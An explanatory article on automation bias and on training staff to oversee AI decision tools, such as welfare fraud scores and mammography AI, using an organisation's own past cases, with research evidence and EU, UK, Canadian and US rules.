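# Training staff on AI decision systems with an organisation's own past cases

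## What decision tools ask of the people who use them

A decision tool is an AI system that scores, ranks, flags or recommends, and leaves a person to make or confirm the decision. Hospitals use such tools to mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, employers use them to rank job applicants, and public agencies use them to select claims for closer review. All of these tools make mistakes, and organisations usually rely on their staff to notice them. One way to prepare staff to do this is own-case training, in which they practise on the organisation's own past cases, including some that the tool got wrong.

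### From data to decision

Most decision tools compare data about a case with patterns in earlier cases and produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1. Someone at the organisation chooses a threshold, and the tool flags every case that scores above it. A person then looks at the evidence and decides. Here, "output" means anything the tool shows that person, whether a score, a flag, a ranking or a recommendation.

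In 2023 the City of Amsterdam piloted a tool like this, called Smart Check, to help caseworkers choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, applicants who scored above a threshold of 0.56 went on to further investigation. Such a threshold can't be derived from the mathematics alone. With a lower one, the city would have caught more of the problem applications but also investigated more people who had done nothing wrong.

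Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a larger system, which checks requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in the year to March 2025. The tool's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists live claim data as the input and a probability of fraud as the output. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Unusually, the employee isn't shown the score or told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so employees can't infer from a referral alone that the model rated the request as high-risk. The record lists "N/A" under "required training", which makes some sense for staff who never see the model's output, but staff who do see a model's output can come to rely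 on it.

### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

An invented benefits office illustrates the risk of relying on a tool's output. The office receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 contain a serious error, such as undeclared income that would change the payment. Its tool flags 100 claims, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and misses the other 10 claims with serious errors. An officer decides every claim and can see whether the tool flagged it.

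| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool's 60 wrong flags and 10 misses make it wrong on 70 claims, or 7%. It is still useful, because a flagged claim is eight times as likely as the average claim to contain a serious error (40% against 5%). The overall error rate is a poor guide to the tool's value. A tool that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 50 claims, or 5%, but would be worthless. Likewise, an officer who always agreed with the tool would be right on 93% of claims but would contribute nothing.

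Officers need different skills to catch wrong flags and missed claims. An officer who opens a flagged claim already has a suspicion to test, and six times in ten it is mistaken. The officer has to know which innocent circumstances resemble an error, weigh the evidence, and be willing to clear the claim. An officer looking for missed claims has no suspicion to start from, and reading all 900 unflagged claims will turn up one serious error for every 90 files. The officer has to keep reading carefully while rarely finding anything, and has to find time to do so even though the office probably bought the tool to save time.

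Some systems give staff no such opportunity. DWP automatically approves any request that neither the model nor another fraud control picks out, so no employee, however well trained, can notice what the model missed outside the control group.

### Overrides and reliance

An override is a person's decision to depart from the tool's output. It is correct if the output was wrong. The officers in the example have 70 chances to override correctly, by clearing the 60 claims the tool wrongly flagged and stopping the 10 it wrongly let through. The tool was right about the other 930 claims, so overriding it on any of those would be a mistake.

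An officer who acts on a wrong output, for example by withholding payment on one of the 60 wrongly flagged claims, commits an error of commission. An officer who misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, for example by paying one of the 10 missed claims, commits an error of omission. Both errors are typical of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. An officer who clears a rightly flagged claim on a hunch has made this mistake.

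The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how they feel about a system, while reliance is behaviour. Someone can distrust a tool and follow it anyway, perhaps because many cases are waiting.

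Counting overrides also does not measure how well staff can tell the tool's right outputs from its wrong ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Suppose two officers each clear 30 of the 100 flagged claims. The first clears only wrongly flagged claims. The second picks claims at random, and so on average clears 18 wrongly flagged claims and 12 that did contain a serious error. Both override the tool equally often, but only the first can tell when it is wrong. Training that only makes people more suspicious will produce more overrides, but may not improve their discrimination.

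### Evidence that people follow wrong outputs

Research on automation bias began in aviation, well before the current generation of AI. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found errors of omission and commission among both novices and experts.

In the best-known demonstration with a medical AI tool, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious such an image looks. Each image was shown with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

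Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

The researchers had simulated the AI suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening. Another reason for caution about the size is that the radiologists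 saw a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the two figures combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones.

Comparing each person's judgement with and without the tool avoids that last problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but they replaced a right answer with the system's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had put that rate between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% rate can't be compared directly with the higher mammography figures, because it counts only reversals of a right answer, whereas Dratsch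 and colleagues counted every wrong answer that radiologists gave under wrong advice.

Both experiments concern advice that was given but wrong. The most telling study of problems that a tool fails to flag is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without a commercial AI tool and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the tool and 39% with it. But on the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly passed as healthy rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it.

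The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports their explanation that readers put less effort into searching when the AI had not highlighted the right area. Hall also takes the second result to mean that radiologists handle wrong flags well. That seems generous, since at 39% they still raised the alarm over about six in ten of those healthy cases. The study was also small, and it used one vendor's software and a set of cases that the researchers had deliberately filled with AI errors. Still, the two results went in opposite directions with the same readers and the same tool, which is good reason to treat wrong flags and misses as separate problems in the benefits office too.

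The tools can still be worth using. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The same weakness appears when people take advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

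It is harder to say how strong the bias is in a particular office. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, concludes that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. In the benefits office, officers might check a wage figure against a payslip more reliably than they judge whether two people live as a couple, and they might check more carefully if they will have to defend the decision.

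A small extra step can change how often people override an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The extra typing led people to reject fewer of the wrong figures but also fewer of the right ones, and overall accuracy barely changed.

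### What own-case training adds

Beck and colleagues also compared how often people caught different kinds of error. Participants corrected 82% of slips such as a confused digit, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected 31% of the errors that could be recognised only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were on the screen the whole time. The experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage is based on very few items and the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is still plausible, and it is awkward for any organisation whose decisions depend on its own rules.

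Own-case training is aimed at errors of that sort. It uses case histories, each of which records the evidence available at the time of one past case, the output, the human decision and what the organisation later learned. Trainees judge the case themselves before they learn the outcome, and then compare their reasoning with an agreed answer. A general course in AI literacy has a broader aim, which Bengio and colleagues roughly define as the ability to use AI tools effectively and beneficially. Such a course might explain how AI systems learn from data, why they make mistakes and why people over-trust them, and the same lesson can serve a nurse and a benefits officer. It teaches the officer that some flags are wrong, while own-case training is supposed to teach which ones. Suppose that many of the 60 wrong flags fall on seasonal workers, whose uneven pay resembles undeclared income. An officer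 who has worked through several of those claims knows what to look for in the next one, which no general course could have taught.

Real tools do make mistakes in patterns. DWP's fairness assessment of its tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer claimants in some age groups than those aged 35 to 44, even though its referrals in those groups were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. Staff could also learn from a pattern like that, but DWP counted a referral as correct if an employee went on to refuse the payment, so its figures include any mistakes the employees made. Amsterdam built its tool from past investigations, which, as Lighthouse Reports noted, may have carried caseworkers' biases into the model. Past decisions can mislead trainees in the same way, unless the organisation has found out which of them were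 right.

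## Deciding who is trained, and for what

The officers who decide claims need training, but other staff may need it too, because several of them may handle a wrong output before it does any harm. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes that employers list their AI systems and the people who interact with them, then sort those people by how closely they work with AI and how much depends on it, whatever their seniority. All staff would learn basics such as which systems the organisation uses. People who need AI for their work would also learn how their systems fail, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would learn to spot malfunctions and decide when to override the system.

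This sorting is too coarse for decision tools. A benefits officer and the supervisor who approves the officer's overrides would both be in the top group, although they need different practice. Employees who are scored by a tool but don't use it would get only the basics.

### Following a claim through the office

An organisation can make a more detailed list of roles by following one case from start to finish and noting who sees the output, who can change the result and who is affected by it. In the invented benefits office, the tool scores each claim and an officer decides it. The officer needs a supervisor's approval to override the tool. A claimant who loses can appeal, and an appeals officer reviews the claim afresh. The tool also has an owner, who chooses the threshold, deals with the vendor and, if necessary, switches the tool off.

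For each role, the office needs a short list of things that an observer could watch the person do, such as "clears a wrongly flagged claim and cites the payslip that settles it". "Understands the tool's limits" doesn't belong on the list, because nobody can see it happen.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Past cases to practise on |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Clear a wrongly flagged claim and cite the evidence; find a serious error in an unflagged claim; give reasons that don't rest on the flag | Wrong flags, misses, and claims the tool got right |
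| Supervisor | Approve or refuse an override on the evidence in the file; pick out claims where an officer went along with a wrong output | Pairs of similar overrides, one right and one wrong; wrong outputs that officers accepted |
| Appeals officer | Judge the claim before reading the first decision; tell the claimant what part the tool played; report errors that keep coming back | Decisions that the office reversed on appeal, and some that it upheld |
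| System owner | Work out what a new threshold would do to wrong flags and misses; tell a pattern of errors from a run of bad luck; decide when to suspend the tool | Batches of claims from a period when the tool went wrong and from a normal one |

Supervisors who see only overrides get a lopsided view of the tool. Suppose officers clear 35 of the 100 flagged claims and are right about 30 of them. The supervisor sees those 35 claims but not the other 30 wrongly flagged claims, on which the officers followed the tool. The only officer mistakes the supervisor sees are therefore the five wrong overrides, and the supervisor could easily conclude that officers override too much. To correct this, the office can also send the supervisor a sample of claims on which officer and tool agreed.

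Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides may discourage staff from making them. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer of the AI system's figures when they had to type in a corrected value. Asking a superior for permission is probably a stronger deterrent, so supervisors need practice in approving good overrides quickly as well as in refusing bad ones.

When the tool and the first officer seem to agree against a claimant, the officer may simply have followed the tool's flag. Judging the claim before reading the earlier decision helps an appeals officer avoid counting this as two opinions. Appeals mostly reveal wrong flags that lost claimants money, because claimants who were overpaid when the tool missed an error usually have no reason to complain.

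The system owner needs batches of cases because a single claim is little evidence of a pattern. Three wrong flags on seasonal workers in one week might be chance. DWP compared referrals across age groups and found that its model treated them differently, which no individual file would have shown.

In a small office, one person may hold two of these roles and need both kinds of practice. Employees who never see the system's output, like DWP's reviewers, need practice in judging claims but not in handling flags.

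### Employees whom a tool scores

Suppose the benefits office also buys a tool that scores its officers. Each month the tool combines the number of claims an officer closed with the average time per claim, and officers with low scores get a performance review. The team leader who runs the review is now the front-line user of a decision tool and needs the same training as any other user, with past reviews in place of past claims. The officers need something different, because one who reads unflagged claims carefully, as the office has trained them to do, will close fewer claims and may score badly.

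Employees can encounter similar tools when they apply for a promotion or when software assigns their shifts. To question a result, they have to know that a tool was involved, and they usually can't tell this from the decision itself. A rejection within two minutes suggests automation, but a tool may also have been involved in one that takes two weeks. So it is better to teach employees where the employer discloses its tools (a register on the intranet, say, or a line in the review letter) than how to look for clues. Trainees could take five past decisions, with the letters sent to employees, and mark which ones involved a tool and what it scored. If most trainees can't tell, the employer should rewrite its letters.

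The next skill is asking useful questions, such as what data the tool used, what its output was, how much that output counted, who made the decision and whether that person was free to depart from the score. Questions about data are often the most productive because employees know better than anyone what they did at work that month and can check the record. Few employees could make much use of a description of the model's mathematics.

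A past case might concern an officer whose score fell sharply in March. The officer had spent four days that month training new colleagues, and the tool had counted those days as ordinary days with no claims closed. The trainee starts with only the score and the review letter, and has to ask for the underlying data and compare it with the officer's calendar to find the four days.

Finally, the trainee writes a challenge that identifies the mistake, includes the evidence and states the result the employee wants. It should go to someone with the power to correct that kind of mistake. A team leader can correct four wrongly counted days or make allowance for circumstances missing from the data, such as an unusually hard set of claims. But an officer who objects to speed as a measure of good work is challenging the tool's design, and that complaint should go to the system owner or the employees'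 representatives.

The exercises should include some scores that were fair and some challenges that rightly failed. Otherwise employees will learn to distrust every score, which is no more useful than trusting every one.

Some of this training could teach staff to game the score, since an officer who learns that faster work scores higher may start to rush. But the exercises on data errors and complaint routes don't require the employer to reveal how the model weighs each factor, and a score that becomes unreliable once staff know what it measures was a poor basis for performance reviews anyway. A more serious problem is that the employer picks the cases and has reason to leave out embarrassing ones. Employee representatives could help choose the cases and point out when colleagues would recognise someone even without a name, which is a real risk in a small team.

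### What EU law requires

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work. A benefits office in the EU would normally be a deployer.

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The new article also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

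Much of the old duty survives the amendment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that organisations must still take account of what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The proposal of November 2025 would have removed the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the final version as an "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

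The practical change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because there was never a test for "sufficient". In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written for the old wording, the European Commission already told organisations that they did not have to measure employees' knowledge or obtain a certificate, though they could keep an internal record of training. But it warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and that a person who checks an AI system's work needs skills suited to that system.

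The Commission also read Article 4 as covering anyone in the organisation who deals directly with an AI system, as well as contractors. On that reading, an employer can comply without training employees who are scored by a tool but don't deal with it directly, even though the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons". However, the Act lets member states adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, or encourage collective agreements that go further.

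National authorities handle enforcement, and their powers began on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority. The Act sets no EU-wide fine specifically for breaches of Article 4. Cabral (2025) notes that countries can create their own penalties but warns that these may be inconsistent. Cabral also expects people who sue to struggle to prove that they suffered damage and that the AI system's behaviour caused it. The Commission thought a penalty more likely if authorities could trace an incident to a lack of training.

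The Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the stand-alone ones, which include tools for recruiting and evaluating workers and for deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

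Article 26 puts matching duties on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*, online copy). A course can supply only part of this. An officer who can recognise a wrong flag still lacks support if they have four minutes per claim, and lacks authority if their supervisor refuses every override.

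Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, so training the system owner is also a legal concern. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for training purposes if appeals take longer, because a case history is of little use until the organisation knows how the case turned out.

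Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must also tell those people that it is being used. Neither duty requires the employer to teach anyone what to do with the information.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who must fulfil it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
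| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Assign competent overseers and inform workers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers delayed them, citing late technical standards as one reason. High-risk systems built into products, such as toys and lifts, now have until 2 August 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the change.

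If an employer puts a hiring tool into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that already has its tool could therefore wait until then to meet Article 26, although Article 4 applies to it now.

The delay also affects the right to an explanation. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a right under Article 86 to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems, and a right to complain to the national authority. But as the Council of the EU noted in a working paper on the proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has little effect before then.

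Until that date, employees in the EU can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It lets them obtain the personal data an employer holds about them. If a significant decision was fully automated, they can generally also contest it and ask for a person to review it. If a tool scores employees, their training should teach them how to use these rights.

### Rules outside the EU

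Under Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, first issued in 2019, training requirements depend on a system's likely impact. There are none at the lowest of the four impact levels. The second level requires documentation on the system's design and functions, and the third adds training courses. At the highest level, the courses must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff completed them.

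In Britain, AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, is more specific about what to teach. It advises organisations to teach reviewers how a system works, when it is likely to be wrong, and how to explain why they accepted or rejected an output. The British government's main training programme has a broader purpose. According to Velasco and colleagues, it aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, partly through free short courses that lead to a digital badge.

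US policy also distinguishes between people who operate AI and the wider workforce. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to ensure adequate training for people who operate "high-impact" AI. Velasco and colleagues report that an executive order promotes AI literacy in the wider workforce through schools and apprenticeships but does not oblige employers to take part.

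Neither these regimes nor the EU's specifies how many cases a reviewer should practise on, what share of them the tool should have got wrong, or how often training should be repeated. None sets a standard for showing that reviewers' decisions improved. Even Canada's strictest level requires only proof that staff completed the course, and an officer who has completed it may still accept every wrong flag.

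### Flexibility and box-ticking

Critics fear that such loose duties encourage employers to buy a course, file the attendance list and change nothing. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. Many courses, they argue, teach staff to be productive with AI, which is a different skill from recognising when it misleads them, and sellers have little incentive to test whether staff learned anything. They think the softer wording reduces employers' legal exposure without making the duty any clearer. They also don't want mandatory certificates, at least until researchers have a validated way to measure learning, because certificates would only make superficial compliance look rigorous.

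EU lawmakers defended the change in the amending regulation, writing that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and put an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. KI-Campus, a German learning platform for AI, welcomed the result as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026).

The lawmakers have the better argument on general literacy. An advertising agency that drafts slogans with a chatbot has almost nothing in common with a benefits office that withholds payments, so a single standard would be trivial for the office or excessive for the agency. The argument is weaker for decision tools, where a badly trained officer's mistake harms somebody else. The EU kept a stricter duty for those tools in Article 26 but postponed it. The postponement probably matters more than the new wording of Article 4 to people whose claims or job applications go through such a tool in the meantime.

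## What generic courses and warnings achieve, and the case for using one's own cases

An employer that has to train its staff can buy a general course on AI or put a warning on the screen that shows the tool's output. Researchers have tested both, mostly on students and doctors, and mostly within a few days of the teaching. Some courses and warnings reduced mistakes, but people who received them still followed many wrong outputs.

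### Doctors who had taken an AI course

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

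Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

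The trial can't show whether the course helped, because no untrained group saw the same flawed recommendations. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a plan to train every doctor and compare only flawed with unflawed advice. The course could have halved the damage or made no difference, depending on whether untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall or 14. The trial does establish that doctors can remain vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course that includes lessons on critical evaluation.

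An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also lacked an untrained group. Among the 58 physicians who finished it, those who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they rejected or overlooked some good advice. A course for such doctors has to help them accept more right answers as well as catch more wrong ones.

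In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, and ranked them again after using a chatbot. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Students whose accuracy didn't change rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did. The students whose accuracy changed had apparently noticed that the chatbot influenced them, but not whether it had helped. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown here too.

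### Courses tested against no course

Two studies of school pupils did include an untrained group, and their results differ. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year pupils to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles using ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, the text made pupils more likely to reject correct recommendations.

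*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the answer, and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils from classes that hadn't attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

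Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, while the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%). After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Workshop pupils therefore seem to have been better at telling good prompts and answers from poor ones, rather than more suspicious in general.

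This evidence is weaker than a fully randomised trial would provide. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Still, practice plausibly explains why the workshop helped when reading a text did not. The exercises came from subjects other than science, which counts against the idea that people learn only from cases close to their own work.

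Most of these studies concern chatbots, which give explanations in fluent prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, although none of the studies in Sánchez's review tested this directly. If confident language does have this effect, staff who see only a score or a flag may be easier to train than chatbot users.

### Warnings about errors

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so even a small benefit would justify one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and had to diagnose the disease from whichever colour was in the majority. A simulated AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 images. It was right on five kinds of image and wrong on all ten images of a sixth kind,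 in which one colour outnumbered the other by 60 to 40.

The table gives the share of those ten images that participants misjudged while the AI was on.

| Experiment | What the warned group read | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1 (same students) | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% | – |
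| 2 (198 adults online) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 30% | – |
| 3 (243 adults online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, warning students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong significantly reduced their errors, but only in the second half of the images. The equivalent statement that 80% were correct had no significant effect. The warned students did as well as the others on images where the AI was right.

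The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and this time the warned and unwarned groups hardly differed. Both did far worse on the ten images than people who worked without the AI. The AI helped with other difficult images, but across all 60 images, people who used it made about twice as many errors as those who didn't (6% against 3%).

More than 80% of the participants in each AI group reported noticing that the AI made mistakes, and on average those people estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Even so, participants followed the AI about a third of the time on the one kind of image where it always failed. A general warning added little to what they had worked out for themselves and did not identify the images that needed a second look.

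An earlier study of hiring found that people can check more without choosing better. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to play the part of recruiters and pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and for each job the researchers made it overrate two and underrate one. Some participants first read that such systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, against 8 in the control group, but they didn't pick significantly more suitable applicants for either job.

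The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, but this changed neither how much they checked nor whom they chose. The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since every group chose, on average, more than four suitable applicants out of five. But an employer that judged the warning by staff's ratings of their own decisions would have concluded that it worked without good evidence.

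Stronger warnings can backfire. Peters and Scharlau encouraged people to distrust an AI system whose advice on classifying images got worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, the warnings did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

One reason may be that most tools are right much more often than they are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on four ways of displaying AI advice, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because right advice was three times as common, they overrode it more than twice as many times as wrong advice. If a warning had raised both override rates by 10 percentage points, it would have added 2.5 correct overrides and 7.5 wrong ones in every 100 cases.

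In the invented benefits office, a similar warning to "be more critical of the tool" can't suit both flagged and unflagged claims. Six in ten flags are wrong, so an officer who cleared ten more flagged claims at random would be right about six and would let through four with serious errors. An officer who stopped 90 more unflagged claims at random would be right about one.

### Cues about the case in hand

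If people need to know which outputs to doubt, they could be told while they decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 72 physicians who had already taken AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

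The researchers based the signal on ratings from three other language models. According to the trial's registration, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, red meant these models' average confidence in the recommendation was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Green meant they fully agreed with it, and orange covered everything in between. Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, but the margin of error was wide (1.4 to 13.9 points), so the true benefit might be small.

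The trial tested the two cues together, but the coloured signal probably had more effect. A physician who knows only that ChatGPT is, say, 80% accurate can't tell which fifth of its answers to question. The colours also gave physicians a second opinion, which a reminder to be careful does not. A benefits office could use such a signal if it had a reliable one, but it seldom has three other tools that score the same claims, so its officers will largely have to judge for themselves which outputs to question.

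### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention.

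The later experiments support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated. Trained doctors still scored lower when the advice they received contained errors, and warned participants still followed a tool that was plainly wrong. The claim is too strong if it means instruction has no effect. Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced errors in two of three experiments, and Clerc and colleagues' workshop improved pupils' judgement. Kupfer and colleagues also describe an older flight-simulator study in which people taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. In other experiments they review, people relied less on a system after experiencing its failures in practice sessions.

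The pessimism may still be justified for busy workplaces. Vicente and Matute's online participants had one easy task that took about a quarter of an hour, and they had read the warning minutes earlier. A benefits officer has a queue of claims and may have taken the course last spring. If the bias comes partly from divided attention, an officer who understands it well will still miss things for lack of time. Repeating the training might help officers remember the lesson, but it would not give them more time for each claim.

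### The argument for own cases

Staff usually know that the tool makes mistakes, and may even know how often. They also need to recognise which outputs are likely to be wrong and know what evidence would show whether they are, which a warning does not teach. The argument that an organisation's own past cases can teach this has three premises: the tool's errors cluster in particular kinds of case, staff have information that the tool lacks, and practice carries over best to similar tasks.

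**Errors cluster in particular types of case.** Suppose that 30 of the benefits office's 100 flagged claims come from seasonal workers, and that 24 of those flags are wrong. Then 80% of flags on seasonal workers are wrong, compared with 51% of the other flags (36 of 70). An officer who knows this has a reason to start with the worker's contract and payslips, but still has to read each claim, because clearing them all would let six serious errors through. The evidence that separates those six claims from the other 24 is easier to learn from the claims themselves than from a statistic.

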